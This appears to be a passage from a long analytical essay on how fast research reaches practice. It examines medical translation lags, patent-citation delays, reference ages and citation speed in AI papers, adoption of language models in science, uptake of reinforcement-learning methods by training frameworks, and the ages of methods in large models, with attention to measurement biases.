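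Balas and Bohen got 17 years by adding up the lengths of successive stages, each taken from a different study. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, so the total could be anywhere from 17 to 23 years. Grant and colleagues started from advances in the care of newborn babies and followed citations back through four generations of papers. Three of the advances took 17 years, artificial surfactant took 13 and intravenous feeding took 21. The third source, a book by Wratschko, covers the time from discovering a drug to selling it. The review's table gives 17 years as the top of the book's range and 12 as the central figure.

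So the agreement between the three is mostly a coincidence. Other spans in the same review give very different answers:

| From | To | Typical lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of an AIDS trial | End of the trial | 2.6 |
| Start of clinical testing, American drugs | Marketing approval | 7.5 |
| Publication of research | British clinical guideline | 8 |
| First synthesis of a drug | American marketing approval | 11.5 |
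| First description of a treatment | Highly cited study of it | 24 |
| Enabling scientific research | Drug on the market | 28 |

Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way to use in practice. Most stopped at a publication, a guideline or an approval, which are easier to date.

The 24-year figure comes from *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, *Science*, 2008). The paper took treatments described in studies from 1990 to 2004 with more than 1,000 citations each, and traced each treatment back to its first description. The figure is the median lag, and the middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

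The start date accounts for some of that length. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hard Road for Medical Treatments* (2008), seven of the studies tested new uses for well-known compounds. For an old compound, the measured period may begin long before anyone thought of the use that made it famous. Thirteen of the 32 treatments later turned out not to work, or to work less well than the famous study had reported, so the end point is not quite "established treatment".

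The sample includes no treatment that failed before its famous study, and the median gives a typical lag, not a trend. Sorting these cases by date of first description would also make the lag appear to shrink even if it had not, because recently described treatments could be in the sample only if their famous study came quickly, a bias called right truncation.

The typical wait of 24 years covers only research that succeeded. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites work by Contopoulos-Ioannidis that started with prominent basic-science papers showing clear promise for treatment or prevention, then tracked what followed. After 20 years, only 25 percent had led to a clinical trial, so a promising new paper will probably not lead to tests on patients within two decades.

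The best figures in the review for a trend in medicine are DiMasi's estimates for American drugs. The time from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval was 8.2 years in his 1991 study and 7.5 years in his 2003 study. It fell by less than a tenth over a period when computers and then the internet changed how researchers shared results.

### Delays that faster information leaves alone

The fall was so small partly because trials take time. A trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes at least five years, however quickly its designers read the paper that suggested it. In the AIDS research that Morris and colleagues cite, the median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. Researchers then took 1.4 years to submit the results to a journal, and publication took another 0.8 years. Better communication could remove much of the last two delays, but doctors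 would still need time to treat patients and observe the results.

If a treatment takes 17 years to get from discovery to use, and two of those years are spent writing, reviewing and finding papers, eliminating that time would shorten the lag by only about 12 percent.

Regulators and patent offices add delays. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) cites a typical wait of 24 to 30 months between filing a patent application and receiving the patent. These delays depend on rules and staffing, so governments can change them. Japan shortened its drug approval times by changing its policy, according to a study in the review. Manufacturing delays have other causes, since a firm may have to build a plant and then show that every batch comes out the same.

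COVID-19 vaccines are the obvious counterexample. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* asked early in the pandemic how the usual 17 years might become 17 months. British regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Developers overlapped stages of testing that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The main trials also finished quickly because the virus was so widespread that enough volunteers caught it within months. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease would take far longer to record as many infections.

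Fast sharing of the genome helped, but most of the time saved came from funding, a willingness to take risks, and a widespread epidemic. Counting from when the genome was shared also leaves out the years scientists had already spent studying messenger RNA and related coronaviruses.

### How old is the science in a patent?

Patents often cite the scientific papers behind an invention, so they offer far larger samples than surveys or medical histories. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* covers 43.3 million medical papers published between January 1990 and March 2019. Patents had cited 964,403 of them, or about 2 percent. For these papers, the mean delay from publication to first citation in a patent was 4.73 years, with a standard deviation of 4.54 years.

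This study reports how many papers never reached a patent, but the mean delay covers only those that did. Right truncation makes that mean too short. The effect is visible in *Scientific literature cited in patents* (2023), which follows 10,514 papers from Portuguese universities. The number of papers cited rises from the 1990s, then drops for those published from 2020 onwards, which that paper attributes to the long wait for patent citations.

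Citations are also an uncertain sign that an inventor used a paper. Patent examiners add some of them, and *Discoverability matters* (2026) argues that citation counts can't distinguish a paper that shaped an invention from one that somebody merely listed. Clancy notes in *How useful is science* that the average number of scientific papers cited per patent has grown rapidly from almost nothing. A change in the age of cited papers over the same decades could therefore reflect changes in who was citing and why, as much as changes in how fast ideas moved.

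The newest estimate comes from *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), which links patents to earlier papers by shared scientific phrases rather than citations. The phrases come from a dictionary of over 27 million found in papers published between 1900 and 2023. When a patent and paper are linked by a single phrase, the median time from the paper's publication to the patent's grant is 12.3 years. When they share a set of four or more phrases, the median is 7.9 years, though some of these links span 20 years or longer.

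The shorter figure is the better guide to where an invention came from. A single phrase in a patent granted in 2025 matched more than 10,000 earlier papers on average, most of which the inventor cannot have seen, while a set of four or more phrases matched about 11. The 7.9 years also includes the time the patent office took to grant the patent. If these patents took the typical 24 to 30 months to grant, the matching research was between five and six years old when the inventors filed.

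That is close to Mansfield's seven years, but the similarity doesn't show that the lag has stayed the same since 1985. His lag ends at a product and this one at a patent, and many patents never become products. The 2026 medians are also levels rather than trends, and they are measured back from patents, so they leave out papers that led to no patent. Measuring backwards also biases the medians towards short lags while the number of papers is growing.

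### The same papers, counted to patents and to code

Computing research can become usable through code repositories as well as patents. Repositories are online folders of code that others can copy and modify, and most AI researchers use a site called GitHub to share them. Septiandri and colleagues studied 1,747 papers on responsible AI, a field that covers subjects such as fairness, privacy and explainability. Using survival analysis, they estimated that research took more than eight years on average to reach patents and about one year to reach repositories.

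The patent figure is best read as a lower limit. The papers date from 2015 to 2022 and the patent data end in 2022, so no paper had much more than eight years to be cited in a patent. Only 97 of the papers, or 6 percent, had been cited in one. The study's abstract gives "up to" eight years, but its results give more than eight, which fits the data better.

The repository figure is fragile for a different reason. About 49 percent of the papers reached a repository, and the average appears to be the time it took half of a topic's papers to do so. The share was 53 percent for privacy and 47 percent for fairness. That small difference puts the two topics on opposite sides of 50 percent, which would explain why fairness papers could take more than five years while the overall figure was one. Most papers seem to get code either early or never.

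The sample also overrepresents successful papers. Septiandri and colleagues added 57,754 papers to their collection because they had public code, and later dropped papers with fewer citations than years since publication. Both steps raise the share of papers with a repository. The share is probably lower for responsible-AI research as a whole, and where it is well below half, there is no one-year average to report.

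The two end points are also very different events. A paper counts as having entered a repository when its code on GitHub gets its first star or fork, meaning that somebody has bookmarked or copied it. This can happen on the day the paper is published. A patent citation requires somebody to develop an invention, pay to file it and wait for the patent office to process it. Processing takes two or three years, which explains less than half of the gap. The rest comes from the time it takes to find a commercial use, or from firms that use the research without patenting anything.

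Neither event shows that the research made anybody's software fairer or more private, but the choice between them could determine whether there appears to be any acceleration. Mansfield's firms took 7.0 years to turn academic findings into information-processing products. Compared with that, one year to a repository looks like a sevenfold speed-up in computing, while more than eight years to a patent, for the same 1,747 papers, looks like a slowdown.

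## Citation studies: how soon AI papers and models are built upon

Nearly every research paper lists the earlier work it draws on, so researchers can use publication dates to measure the gap between them. They do this in two ways. A paper's reference age is the average age of the works it cites, so a 2024 paper that cites works from 2022, 2020 and 2012 has a reference age of (2 + 4 + 12) ÷ 3 = 6 years. Citation speed is the time a paper takes to collect a set number of citations, such as 25.

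Reference age is measured back from the citing paper, so it avoids right truncation but is still biased by growth in the number of papers. Citation speed is measured forward from the cited paper and can have both biases. As with patents, a citation is only weak evidence that anyone used the cited idea.

### Younger reference lists

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The median age of their references rose from 1990 to 2014, apart from a dip around the turn of the century, and then fell. Works at least ten years old made up about 30 percent of references in 2014 and 17.5 percent in 2021.

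The rest of AI showed the same trend. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, collected about 300,000 papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. In the four AI fields they examined, the mean age of the works cited fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. In the non-AI fields, it mostly held steady or rose.

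| Field | 2013 | 2014 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (general) | 17.6 | 12.2 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| Natural language processing | 10.9 | 9.9 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Machine learning | 10.9 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| High-energy physics | 10.3 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 13.7 |

Much of the headline fall comes from general AI, where the reference age dropped by more than five years between 2013 and 2014 alone. That drop looks more like a change in who was posting papers than a change in how people cite. Measured from 2014, the average across the four fields fell by about a third, from 10.3 to 6.7 years. Most of that fall came before 2019, and in three of the four fields the reference age rose very slightly in 2022.

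### Forgetting or faster research

Singh and colleagues call the trend citational amnesia, by which they mean citing too little of the good, relevant work from the past. They admit that they can't measure this directly, because deciding which old papers deserved a citation takes expert judgement. Nguyen and Eger think this is unfair, arguing that AI researchers produce new knowledge at ever shorter intervals, so older work goes out of date sooner and there is less reason to cite it.

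Growth in the number of papers could lower the average age of references even if researchers are neither forgetting older work sooner nor building on new work faster. Suppose they choose references at random from everything published so far. In a field that has published the same number of papers every year for 24 years, the average reference will be about 12 years old. In a field whose output has long doubled every two years, half of all papers are less than two years old, and the average reference will be about three years old. The averages differ fourfold, although researchers in both fields choose references the same way. As with any lag measured back from the later event, the average falls over time only if growth speeds up.

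The number of NLP papers on arXiv rose from 219 in 2013 to more than 7,000 in 2022, according to Nguyen and Eger. This increase overstates the field's growth, because many researchers were not posting on arXiv in 2013. The archive that Singh and colleagues used, which covers the field's own conferences and journals, added about 2,800 papers in 2015.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, tried to remove the effect of growth in the number of papers. They sampled papers from 20 fields published between 1980 and 2023, and divided each field's mean reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers it published that year. A preference for recent work remained. In NLP, the adjusted reference age had fallen 10.4 percent from its peak, compared with 12.8 percent before adjustment.

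The adjustment seems to work in the wrong direction, however. If growth makes reference lists younger, a correction should raise the figures for years with many papers, but dividing by a larger number lowers them. If a field's output grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year while its mean reference age stays at 10 years, the adjusted figure still falls by a quarter, from 3.3 to 2.5 (using base-ten logarithms). It is also hard to see how a growing field could show a smaller fall with this adjustment than without it.

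In computer science, reference age tended to rise with the number of papers between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.62), but to fall as that number rose between 2010 and 2020 (−0.54). The number of papers alone can't explain both patterns, though a change in its growth rate might.

A change of methods may also have lowered the reference age. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, replaced much of what AI researchers had used before, and Singh and colleagues think it drove the fall after 2014. Someone who trains a neural network to translate has little reason to cite a 1990s paper on hand-built translation rules. Dropping such papers lowers the reference age even if new ideas spread no faster. For example, references aged 1, 2, 3 and 14 years have a mean age of 5. Removing the oldest lowers the mean to 2, although the remaining papers were cited no sooner.

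A one-off replacement of methods would make reference ages fall and then level off, while continuing acceleration would make them keep falling. Reference ages barely changed after 2019 in three of the four AI fields, which favours the first explanation. But *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the median reference age of industry-funded AI papers kept falling from 2018 to 2022, which is some evidence for the second.

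Newer figures exist only for narrow topics. One is reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) finds that the references in 2025 papers on reward models are 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years in papers on evaluation metrics, an older subject. The difference may be only because reward models for language models are a new topic, with few old papers to cite.

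### The longer trend runs the other way

Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2008), in *Long‐term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, studied citations from 1900 to 2004 and found that the age of cited work had risen continuously since the mid-1960s. If science in general were speeding up, that age should have fallen. Larivière and colleagues link the rise to slower growth in science after a long exponential expansion. This fits the arithmetic above, because a literature that grows more slowly is older on average. The two world wars also raised the age of cited work, presumably because scientists published fewer new papers. Online preprints lowered it in some subfields.

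Pan, Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The Memory of Science*, confirmed part of this with 837 million references from 1965 to 2012. The share of references to works between about 6 and 50 years old grew by roughly a quarter, while the shares to very recent and very old work fell.

Until recently, AI followed the same trend as other fields. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (2015) reports that the median age of cited articles in AI journals averaged 6.9 years between 1997 and 2013 and rose by about a tenth of a year annually. The recent fall in this age therefore reversed the earlier trend around 2014, and it can't be part of a centuries-long acceleration like the one economists report for adoption lags.

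### The time to 25 citations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that AI papers now spread faster, in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. They took 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024, grouped them into five-year periods, and measured how many days each paper took to reach 25 citations. The average fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. For the most-cited fifth of papers in computer vision, the time to reach 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400 during the 2010s. Li and colleagues credit preprints and shared code for the general change, and suggest that standard test datasets make results in computer vision quick to check.

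The first average includes only papers that reached 25 citations. The study appeared in May 2026, so a paper from early 2024 had to reach that number within about two years to be included. This makes the figure for the newest period certainly too low. But the steepest fall came between 2010 and 2019, and this bias explains little of it because most papers from that decade had plenty of time to reach 25 citations.

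Growth in the number of papers published is a better explanation. If a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and each has a 1 percent chance of citing a particular paper, that paper collects 10 citations a year and reaches 25 in about 910 days. If the field publishes 2,000 papers a year at the same 1 percent chance, the paper collects 20 citations a year and reaches 25 in about 460 days. The time halves even though no researcher is more likely to use the paper.

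In practice, a field that publishes twice as many papers also has twice as many to cite, so each one's chance of being cited may fall. If it falls to half a percent, the wait goes back to 910 days. Longer reference lists raise that chance. Singh and colleagues found that NLP papers listed 42 percent more references in 2021 than in 2014. If every AI paper collected citations 42 percent faster for that reason, 1,150 days would shrink to about 810, a drop equal to most of the reported fall.

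Preprints also affect the start date. Li and colleagues note that AI papers often receive citations before formal publication. If the count starts at the conference, a paper posted six months earlier has already had about 180 days to collect citations. The measured time shrinks as more authors post early, even if the time from first appearance to the 25th citation stays the same.

A fixed window removes truncation but not the effect of growth in the literature. Using a five-year window, Pan and colleagues found that about 30 percent of science papers from 1980 had no citations, compared with about 10 percent of those from 2005. The total number of references was doubling every 12 years, which they compare to monetary inflation because each citation is worth less than before. A paper from 1965 needed about 50 citations in five years to reach the top 1 percent of its cohort, while one from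 2000 needed more than 100. The 25-citation measure doesn't adjust for this growth. A fair test of citation speed would count citations per thousand papers published or use a threshold that rises as the field grows.

Yao, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *AI Marker-based Large-scale AI Literature Mining*, came closer to measuring use. They searched the methods and experiments sections of 122,446 AI papers from 2005 to 2019 for named techniques, and report that successful methods were spreading to new datasets at a rapidly increasing rate. Naming a technique in an experiment is much better evidence of use than citing it in an introduction. But as a field publishes more papers, its researchers will run more experiments and so try each method on more datasets in a given year.

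### Language models as research tools

The most careful study of use, Trišović's *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), tracked 62 large language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, through 108,514 papers that cited them. Trišović counted a paper as adopting a model only if the model helped produce a scientific result, for example by classifying documents, and excluded background mentions and help with writing. A language model sorted the citing sentences into use and mention. About one in five papers (22,504) qualified as adopters, so an ordinary citation count would have recorded mostly mentions.

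For each model, Trišović divided the yearly number of adopting papers by the number in its best year, and fitted the curve

u(τ) = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²,

where τ is the model's age in years. When β₂ is negative, the curve rises, peaks at τ = −β₁ / (2β₂) and then declines. For all the models released in 2022 taken together, β₁ is 1.05 and β₂ is −0.26, which gives a peak at about 2.0 years.

She then fitted a line to the logarithm of each model's time to peak against its release year. The slope was −0.318, which means time to peak was 27 percent shorter with each later release year (e^(−0.318) ≈ 0.73). Lifespan, the period for which use stays above half its peak, shortened by 23 percent per release year.

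| Release year | Years of data | Age at fitted peak (years) | Date of fitted peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 | start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 | spring 2023 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 | late 2023 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 | start of 2024 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 | mid-2024 |

(The dates in the last column come from adding the age at peak to the release year.)

The data stop at the end of 2025, so a model from 2023 cannot have an observed peak later than two and a half years after release. Trišović excluded models whose fitted peak fell after the data ended, which could have removed the slow cases. She found only three such models, one each from 2020, 2022 and 2023. Nineteen of the 21 models from 2023 had a peak within the data, so the exclusion probably changed little.

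The larger problem is that the curve for 2023 models is fitted to only three yearly points, and a quadratic curve can pass through any three points exactly. Suppose 10 papers adopt a model in its first year, 90 in its second and 100 in its third. Use has risen every year, but the fitted curve peaks at 2.1 years, so the model would count as past its peak. Trišović advises caution about the 2023 estimates. Monthly data would help, but the monthly check she reports combines all the models instead of separating them by release year.

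The sample may also favour models that were adopted quickly, because Trišović required at least three years of observed adoption. Taken literally, this rule includes a 2023 model only if people began using it that year, but it could include a 2019 model that was first used in 2021 or later.

Her main check was to drop the newest models. Time to peak fell by 27 percent with each release year when all models were included, 24 percent without those from 2023, and 18 percent with only those from 2019 to 2021. She argues that if truncation had produced the trend, the reduction would have dropped towards zero. This is reasonable evidence for the direction of the trend, which remains without the cohorts most open to doubt, but weaker evidence for its size, which shrinks by a third. The 2022 estimate is less reliable than those for earlier years but more reliable than the one for 2023. It rests on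 four yearly points, and a more flexible curve puts the peak at 1.6 years instead of 2.0, but only one of that year's 16 models was still rising. For 2023, the checks leave the concern about truncation mostly unresolved.

They also can't rule out that the models peaked at about the same time regardless of age, as the last column of the table suggests. The release dates span four years, but the fitted peaks all fall within about 18 months. If every model had peaked at the start of 2024, those from 2019, 2020 and 2021 would have taken five, four and three years, a reduction of more than 20 percent per release year. A single event, such as the arrival of much better models in 2023, could produce this pattern by giving scientists a reason to abandon all the older ones at once. Incomplete records for 2025 would have a similar effect by making the last year look low for every model. If a single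 event was responsible, the time to peak should stop falling for models released from 2024 onwards, none of which are in the sample.

Even a real fall in time to peak would not prove that scientists take up new models sooner. Suppose the number of papers using a model each year rises by 100 annually until a better model replaces it. Use peaks in year four if the replacement arrives after four years, and in year two if it arrives after two, though scientists adopted the model at the same rate in both cases. Measuring use as a percentage of each model's own peak hides this, because 200 papers and 400 papers both become 100 percent. Trišović's results are therefore better evidence of earlier replacement than of earlier adoption.

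Some of the errors would instead understate the change. Scientists often stop citing a tool once it becomes routine, which would make older models seem to fall out of use earlier than they did. Controlling for the number of parameters, a rough guide to a model's capability, also strengthened the effect slightly, to 30 percent a year.

### AI methods across the sciences

Individual models may become less popular even as more scientists use AI of some kind. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) examined 227 million works from 46 fields, published between 1960 and 2024. They used a language model to find abstracts that described AI as part of the research method, and checked the model against human judgements of 911 abstracts. Use of AI grew exponentially after 2015 in all four broad domains of science, although rapid growth began earlier in some. It remained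 concentrated in a few topics close to computer science and conventional statistics.

Counts of mentions show a larger increase. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the number of papers containing the term "artificial intelligence" in the *Nature* group of journals rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. In *Nature* itself, the number rose roughly fourteenfold, from about 50 to more than 700. Some of the difference is due to the publisher launching new journals during that decade, including one on machine intelligence. Both counts include papers about AI's effects on society, whose authors may not have used AI.

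*From inference to prediction* (2026) cites an estimate that AI had reached more than 98 percent of 333 research fields by 2021, but most researchers in those fields may not have used it.

The early part of any S-shaped curve also looks exponential. Showing that AI is spreading unusually fast would require comparing it with earlier research methods, such as statistical regression, at the same stage. Castro-Torres and colleagues compare AI papers with others in many respects, but their growth figures alone are not enough to tell whether AI's spread is unusual. The general take-off in 2015 came about three years after AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, but more than half a century after the first trainable neural networks of the 1950s.

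## How fast new methods enter training software and large models

Software records come closer than citations to showing use, because programmers keep a dated log of every change to a shared program. Taiheng Pan's *From RL Papers to Framework Code* uses these logs to track new reinforcement learning methods. In this training, a language model writes many answers to a question, a scoring rule rates them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

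Many developers run this process with a training framework, a software package that produces the answers, scores them and updates the model across many processors. If the framework includes a method, users can turn it on with a setting, but otherwise they have to program it themselves. Pan studied seven open-source frameworks, including ByteDance's verl, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL and Hugging Face's TRL.

### Matching papers to code

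For each framework, Pan searched the log for the date when a method first appeared as an option. The same method usually has different names in different frameworks (one is "clip_ratio_high" in verl and "epsilon_high" in TRL), so Pan matched the options to a catalogue of 65 methods. Pan also searched the code for papers' identification numbers, which turned up nine methods that matching option names had not.

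To find out how many methods could have entered a framework, Pan started with 139,135 computer-science papers posted on arXiv between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 6,939 mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning in the title or abstract, and 1,598 proposed what Pan calls a general method, meaning that their main contribution was a new or modified part of the training procedure for language models generally, not just for one task. The papers were classified from their titles and abstracts, but a manual review of 200 papers confirmed the labels of 188. The study therefore has a count of the methods that no framework adopted, which Mansfield's survey of manufacturers lacked.

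Only 37 of the 1,598 methods, or 2.3 percent, reached any of the seven frameworks. Seven methods reached three or more frameworks, and one became a default, which applies unless the user turns it off.

The methods that entered a framework usually did so quickly, with a median of 30 days between a method's first public version and its first framework. This median covers 49 methods published since the start of 2025. They do not correspond exactly to the 37 papers, because some papers contributed several methods and others fell outside the definition of a general method.

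GSPO, a training method that researchers at Alibaba posted in July 2025, is the best example of fast spread. During training, software compares how likely an answer is under the current model with how likely it was under the version that wrote it. GSPO makes this comparison for the whole answer, rather than for each word or piece of a word as earlier methods did. Programmers added it to TRL, a training framework, three days after the paper appeared, and to four other frameworks within a week. Of the 43 other general methods that researchers proposed that month, two reached any framework.

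For five source papers, the code came before the paper. REINFORCE++ was in a framework 55 days before its paper appeared, and the paper's first author is also the first author of the paper on OpenRLHF, one of the frameworks that offer it. A lag measured from publication leaves out earlier events. In a case like this it is also weak evidence of diffusion, because authors can add their own method without anyone else choosing to use it. Of the 37 included papers, 12 were added only through code from their own authors, 18 had code from named outsiders, and the record is unclear for the other seven.

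### A month for some, never for most

Pan also counted how many methods from each quarter's papers entered a framework within 180 days. The count stayed between five and seven in all five quarters, while the number of papers grew from 72 to 386. The share of methods that entered a framework within 180 days therefore fell from 6.9 percent in early 2025 to 1.3 percent in early 2026.

Successful methods entered a framework in about a month, but the typical method did not enter one at all. Adoption will therefore seem immediate to a developer who follows only the successes, even though the author of an average paper will see none.

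It isn't clear that good methods have a harder time than before. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a framework, may lack the time to review more methods. Or the number of methods worth adding may have stayed the same while researchers published more minor variations. The public record somewhat supports the second explanation. Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that stayed out, and nobody had mentioned about 95 percent of those methods in the frameworks' public discussions. When maintainers accepted code, they typically did so in less than a week. But nobody replied to half of the 28 code proposals that they didn't accept, and authors who expect no reply may not propose anything.

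The trend looks more encouraging when methods are counted by the date they arrived, with first arrivals rising from 3 in the first quarter of 2025 to 10 in the fourth. But the count would have risen somewhat even if nothing had changed, because the collection of papers starts in January 2025. A method arriving in the first quarter had to come from a paper less than three months old, while one arriving in the fourth could come from a paper almost a year old.

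### What the included methods had in common

Pan compared 31 papers from 2025 whose methods were included with 150 randomly chosen papers from that year whose methods were not. About 41 percent of the included papers had tested their method on a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 percent of the others. The method was a small change to the existing training formula, such as a different coefficient or limit, in 29 percent of the included papers and 9 percent of the others. Publishing the code made no visible difference, since 44 percent of the papers in each group had done so.

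These are associations, and a team that can train a 30-billion-parameter model probably also has money, experienced engineers and a well-known name, any of which could get a method noticed. Having an industry author doesn't explain the whole gap. Among papers with an industry author, 40 percent of those included used large models, compared with 12 percent of those not included. The gap also remained after Pan removed every paper from a company that maintains a framework, but that left only 19 included papers with a known model size, six of which used a large model.

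Large experiments may persuade maintainers that a method works. They may also lead researchers to problems that maintainers care about, since most widely included methods address failures in long or large training runs. In either case, repeating an experiment on a bigger model would not necessarily improve a team's chances of having its method included.

Programmers changed a median of 88 lines of code for methods that made small changes and 80 for methods that added a new term to the formula. The records therefore don't support the explanation that small changes succeed because they take less work to add.

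### Eighteen months are too short for a trend

The papers in this study span only 18 months, which is too short to establish a long-run trend. Pan's dates give a median lag of 35 days for methods from the first half of 2025, 31 days for the second half and 7 days for 2026. This fall may be misleading, because the 2026 figure rests on only seven methods and leaves out slow ones that have not yet been adopted. VAPO, a method from April 2025, took 14 months, so a 2026 method that slow would not be counted yet.

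Every method from 2025 had at least 260 days to enter a framework. If only arrivals within 260 days count, the median is 17 days for the first half of the year and 31 days for the second, so the slight speed-up becomes a slowdown. That isn't good evidence either, because each half has only about 20 methods, and five of those in the first half come from a single paper.

Comparisons with older methods can exaggerate the speed-up. GRPO, now an option in all seven frameworks, took 350 days to enter this software, from February 2024 to 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made the method famous. PPO, which dates from 2017, took more than five years, but the oldest of the seven frameworks dates from 2020, so PPO could not have been added to any of them in its first few years. The catalogue also includes only those older methods that programmers eventually added.

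How soon a method is added can depend more on the software project's policy than on any change over time. The maintainers of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, advise waiting to add an algorithm until it is three years old, has 200 citations and is widely used. None of the 2025 methods would meet that standard yet, but the maintainers of the reinforcement-learning frameworks have less strict requirements.

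A method's presence in a framework also doesn't show that developers use it. Pan read the technical reports on 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, looking for the 13 recent methods that three or more frameworks offer. The developers of six models said they had used at least one of these methods. Developers trained most of the 13 models with in-house software, so the public frameworks are an imperfect guide to how companies train their largest models.

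### How old the parts of a large model are

Reports on finished models show which methods their developers used. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations from the reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Barnett mainly wanted to estimate how much computing power researchers needed to develop these innovations, but he also recorded when each one first appeared.

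Llama 3 used 24 of these innovations and DeepSeek-V3 used 17, with five in common. Subtracting the date of each innovation from the date of the model's report gives the innovation's age when the report came out. The same calculation is possible for Meta's first LLaMA model, because *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) names 12 methods that are also in Barnett's catalogue.

| Model | Date of report | Innovations dated | Median age (years) | Range (years) |
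|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 12 | 3.2 | 0.8 to 7.5 |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | 24 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 17 | 2.4 | 0 to 10.9 |

The oldest method in Llama 3 is byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into pieces that researchers first applied to translation in 2015. DeepSeek-V3 uses an even older method, a 2014 technique for dividing work inside a graphics processor. An age of zero means the developers published the method with the model.

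Half of the catalogued innovations in these models had already been public for more than two or three years. The median ages show no clear change over time. The median innovation in DeepSeek-V3 was a year younger than in Llama 3, too large a difference to be explained by the five months between the reports. Much of the difference comes from methods that developers invented themselves. Barnett notes that five of DeepSeek-V3's 17 innovations came from DeepSeek itself, and that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work. Without those five, and without the four that Meta developed for Llama 3 or earlier projects, the medians are 3.2 years for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.5 for Llama 3.

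The ages of the methods within a single model can't show whether adoption is getting faster, because in any model the more recently published methods are younger. In Llama 3, the innovations from before 2020 were 5.9 years old on average and those from 2022 onwards were 1.3 years old. This gap follows from the publication dates, since in a model from 2024 a method from 2017 has to be about seven years old and one from 2023 only about one.

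Comparing one generation with the next avoids this mistake but has another problem, because a method's age keeps rising for as long as developers use it. One of the five shared innovations is rotary position embedding, a way of representing where each word stands in a text. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists it among the features of Google's PaLM from April 2022. By Barnett's dates, the method was 1.2 years old in PaLM, 2.1 in LLaMA, 3.5 in Llama 3 and 3.9 in DeepSeek-V3. Only the first figure could be a lag to adoption, and even that is probably too long, since Touvron and colleagues credit the idea to another model, GPTNeo. The later figures show that Meta and DeepSeek had not found a replacement they preferred.

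The median age of a model's parts can rise even as developers adopt new methods faster, if they keep the old ones. It can also fall because a developer drops old methods, even if new ones are adopted at the same speed as before. A proper test would need to identify the first large model that used each method and list the methods that no large model ever used.

LLaMA's newest methods are better evidence of speed, and three of them had been public for nine to eleven months when the model was released. One was FlashAttention, which makes the Transformer's attention calculation use less memory, and another was a set of rules for choosing a model's size and the amount of data to train it on. In 2022, a published method could therefore reach a major model in under a year. The decisions to use these methods came before the release, since training the largest LLaMA took about 21 days on 2,048 processors.

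### Methods that outsiders can't date

All of these dates depend on what developers chose to publish. Barnett left out closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often train at the largest scales. Two years earlier, in *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) checked which of 26 innovations had reached the ten largest documented language models. They had to leave out GPT-4, then the largest training run they knew of, as well as PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, because too little was public about how OpenAI and Google had built them.

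Secrecy can make the measured lag too long or too short. If a company uses a published method and doesn't say so, outsiders will date its first use from some later model, and the lag will look too long. If a company invents a method, uses it privately for a year and then publishes it, the lag from publication to use will look like zero, although everyone else waited a year. The same happens if an academic rediscovers the method and publishes it first. A method that stays secret doesn't appear in the data.

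A change in secrecy could therefore be mistaken for a change in how fast methods are adopted. Suppose companies used to publish their inventions immediately and now hold them back until a model is ready. More methods would appear on the same day as the first model to use them, and the measured lag would fall even though ideas took longer to reach other companies. Three of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue first appeared in the Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 report or in the three months before it, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether they were adopted quickly or published late.

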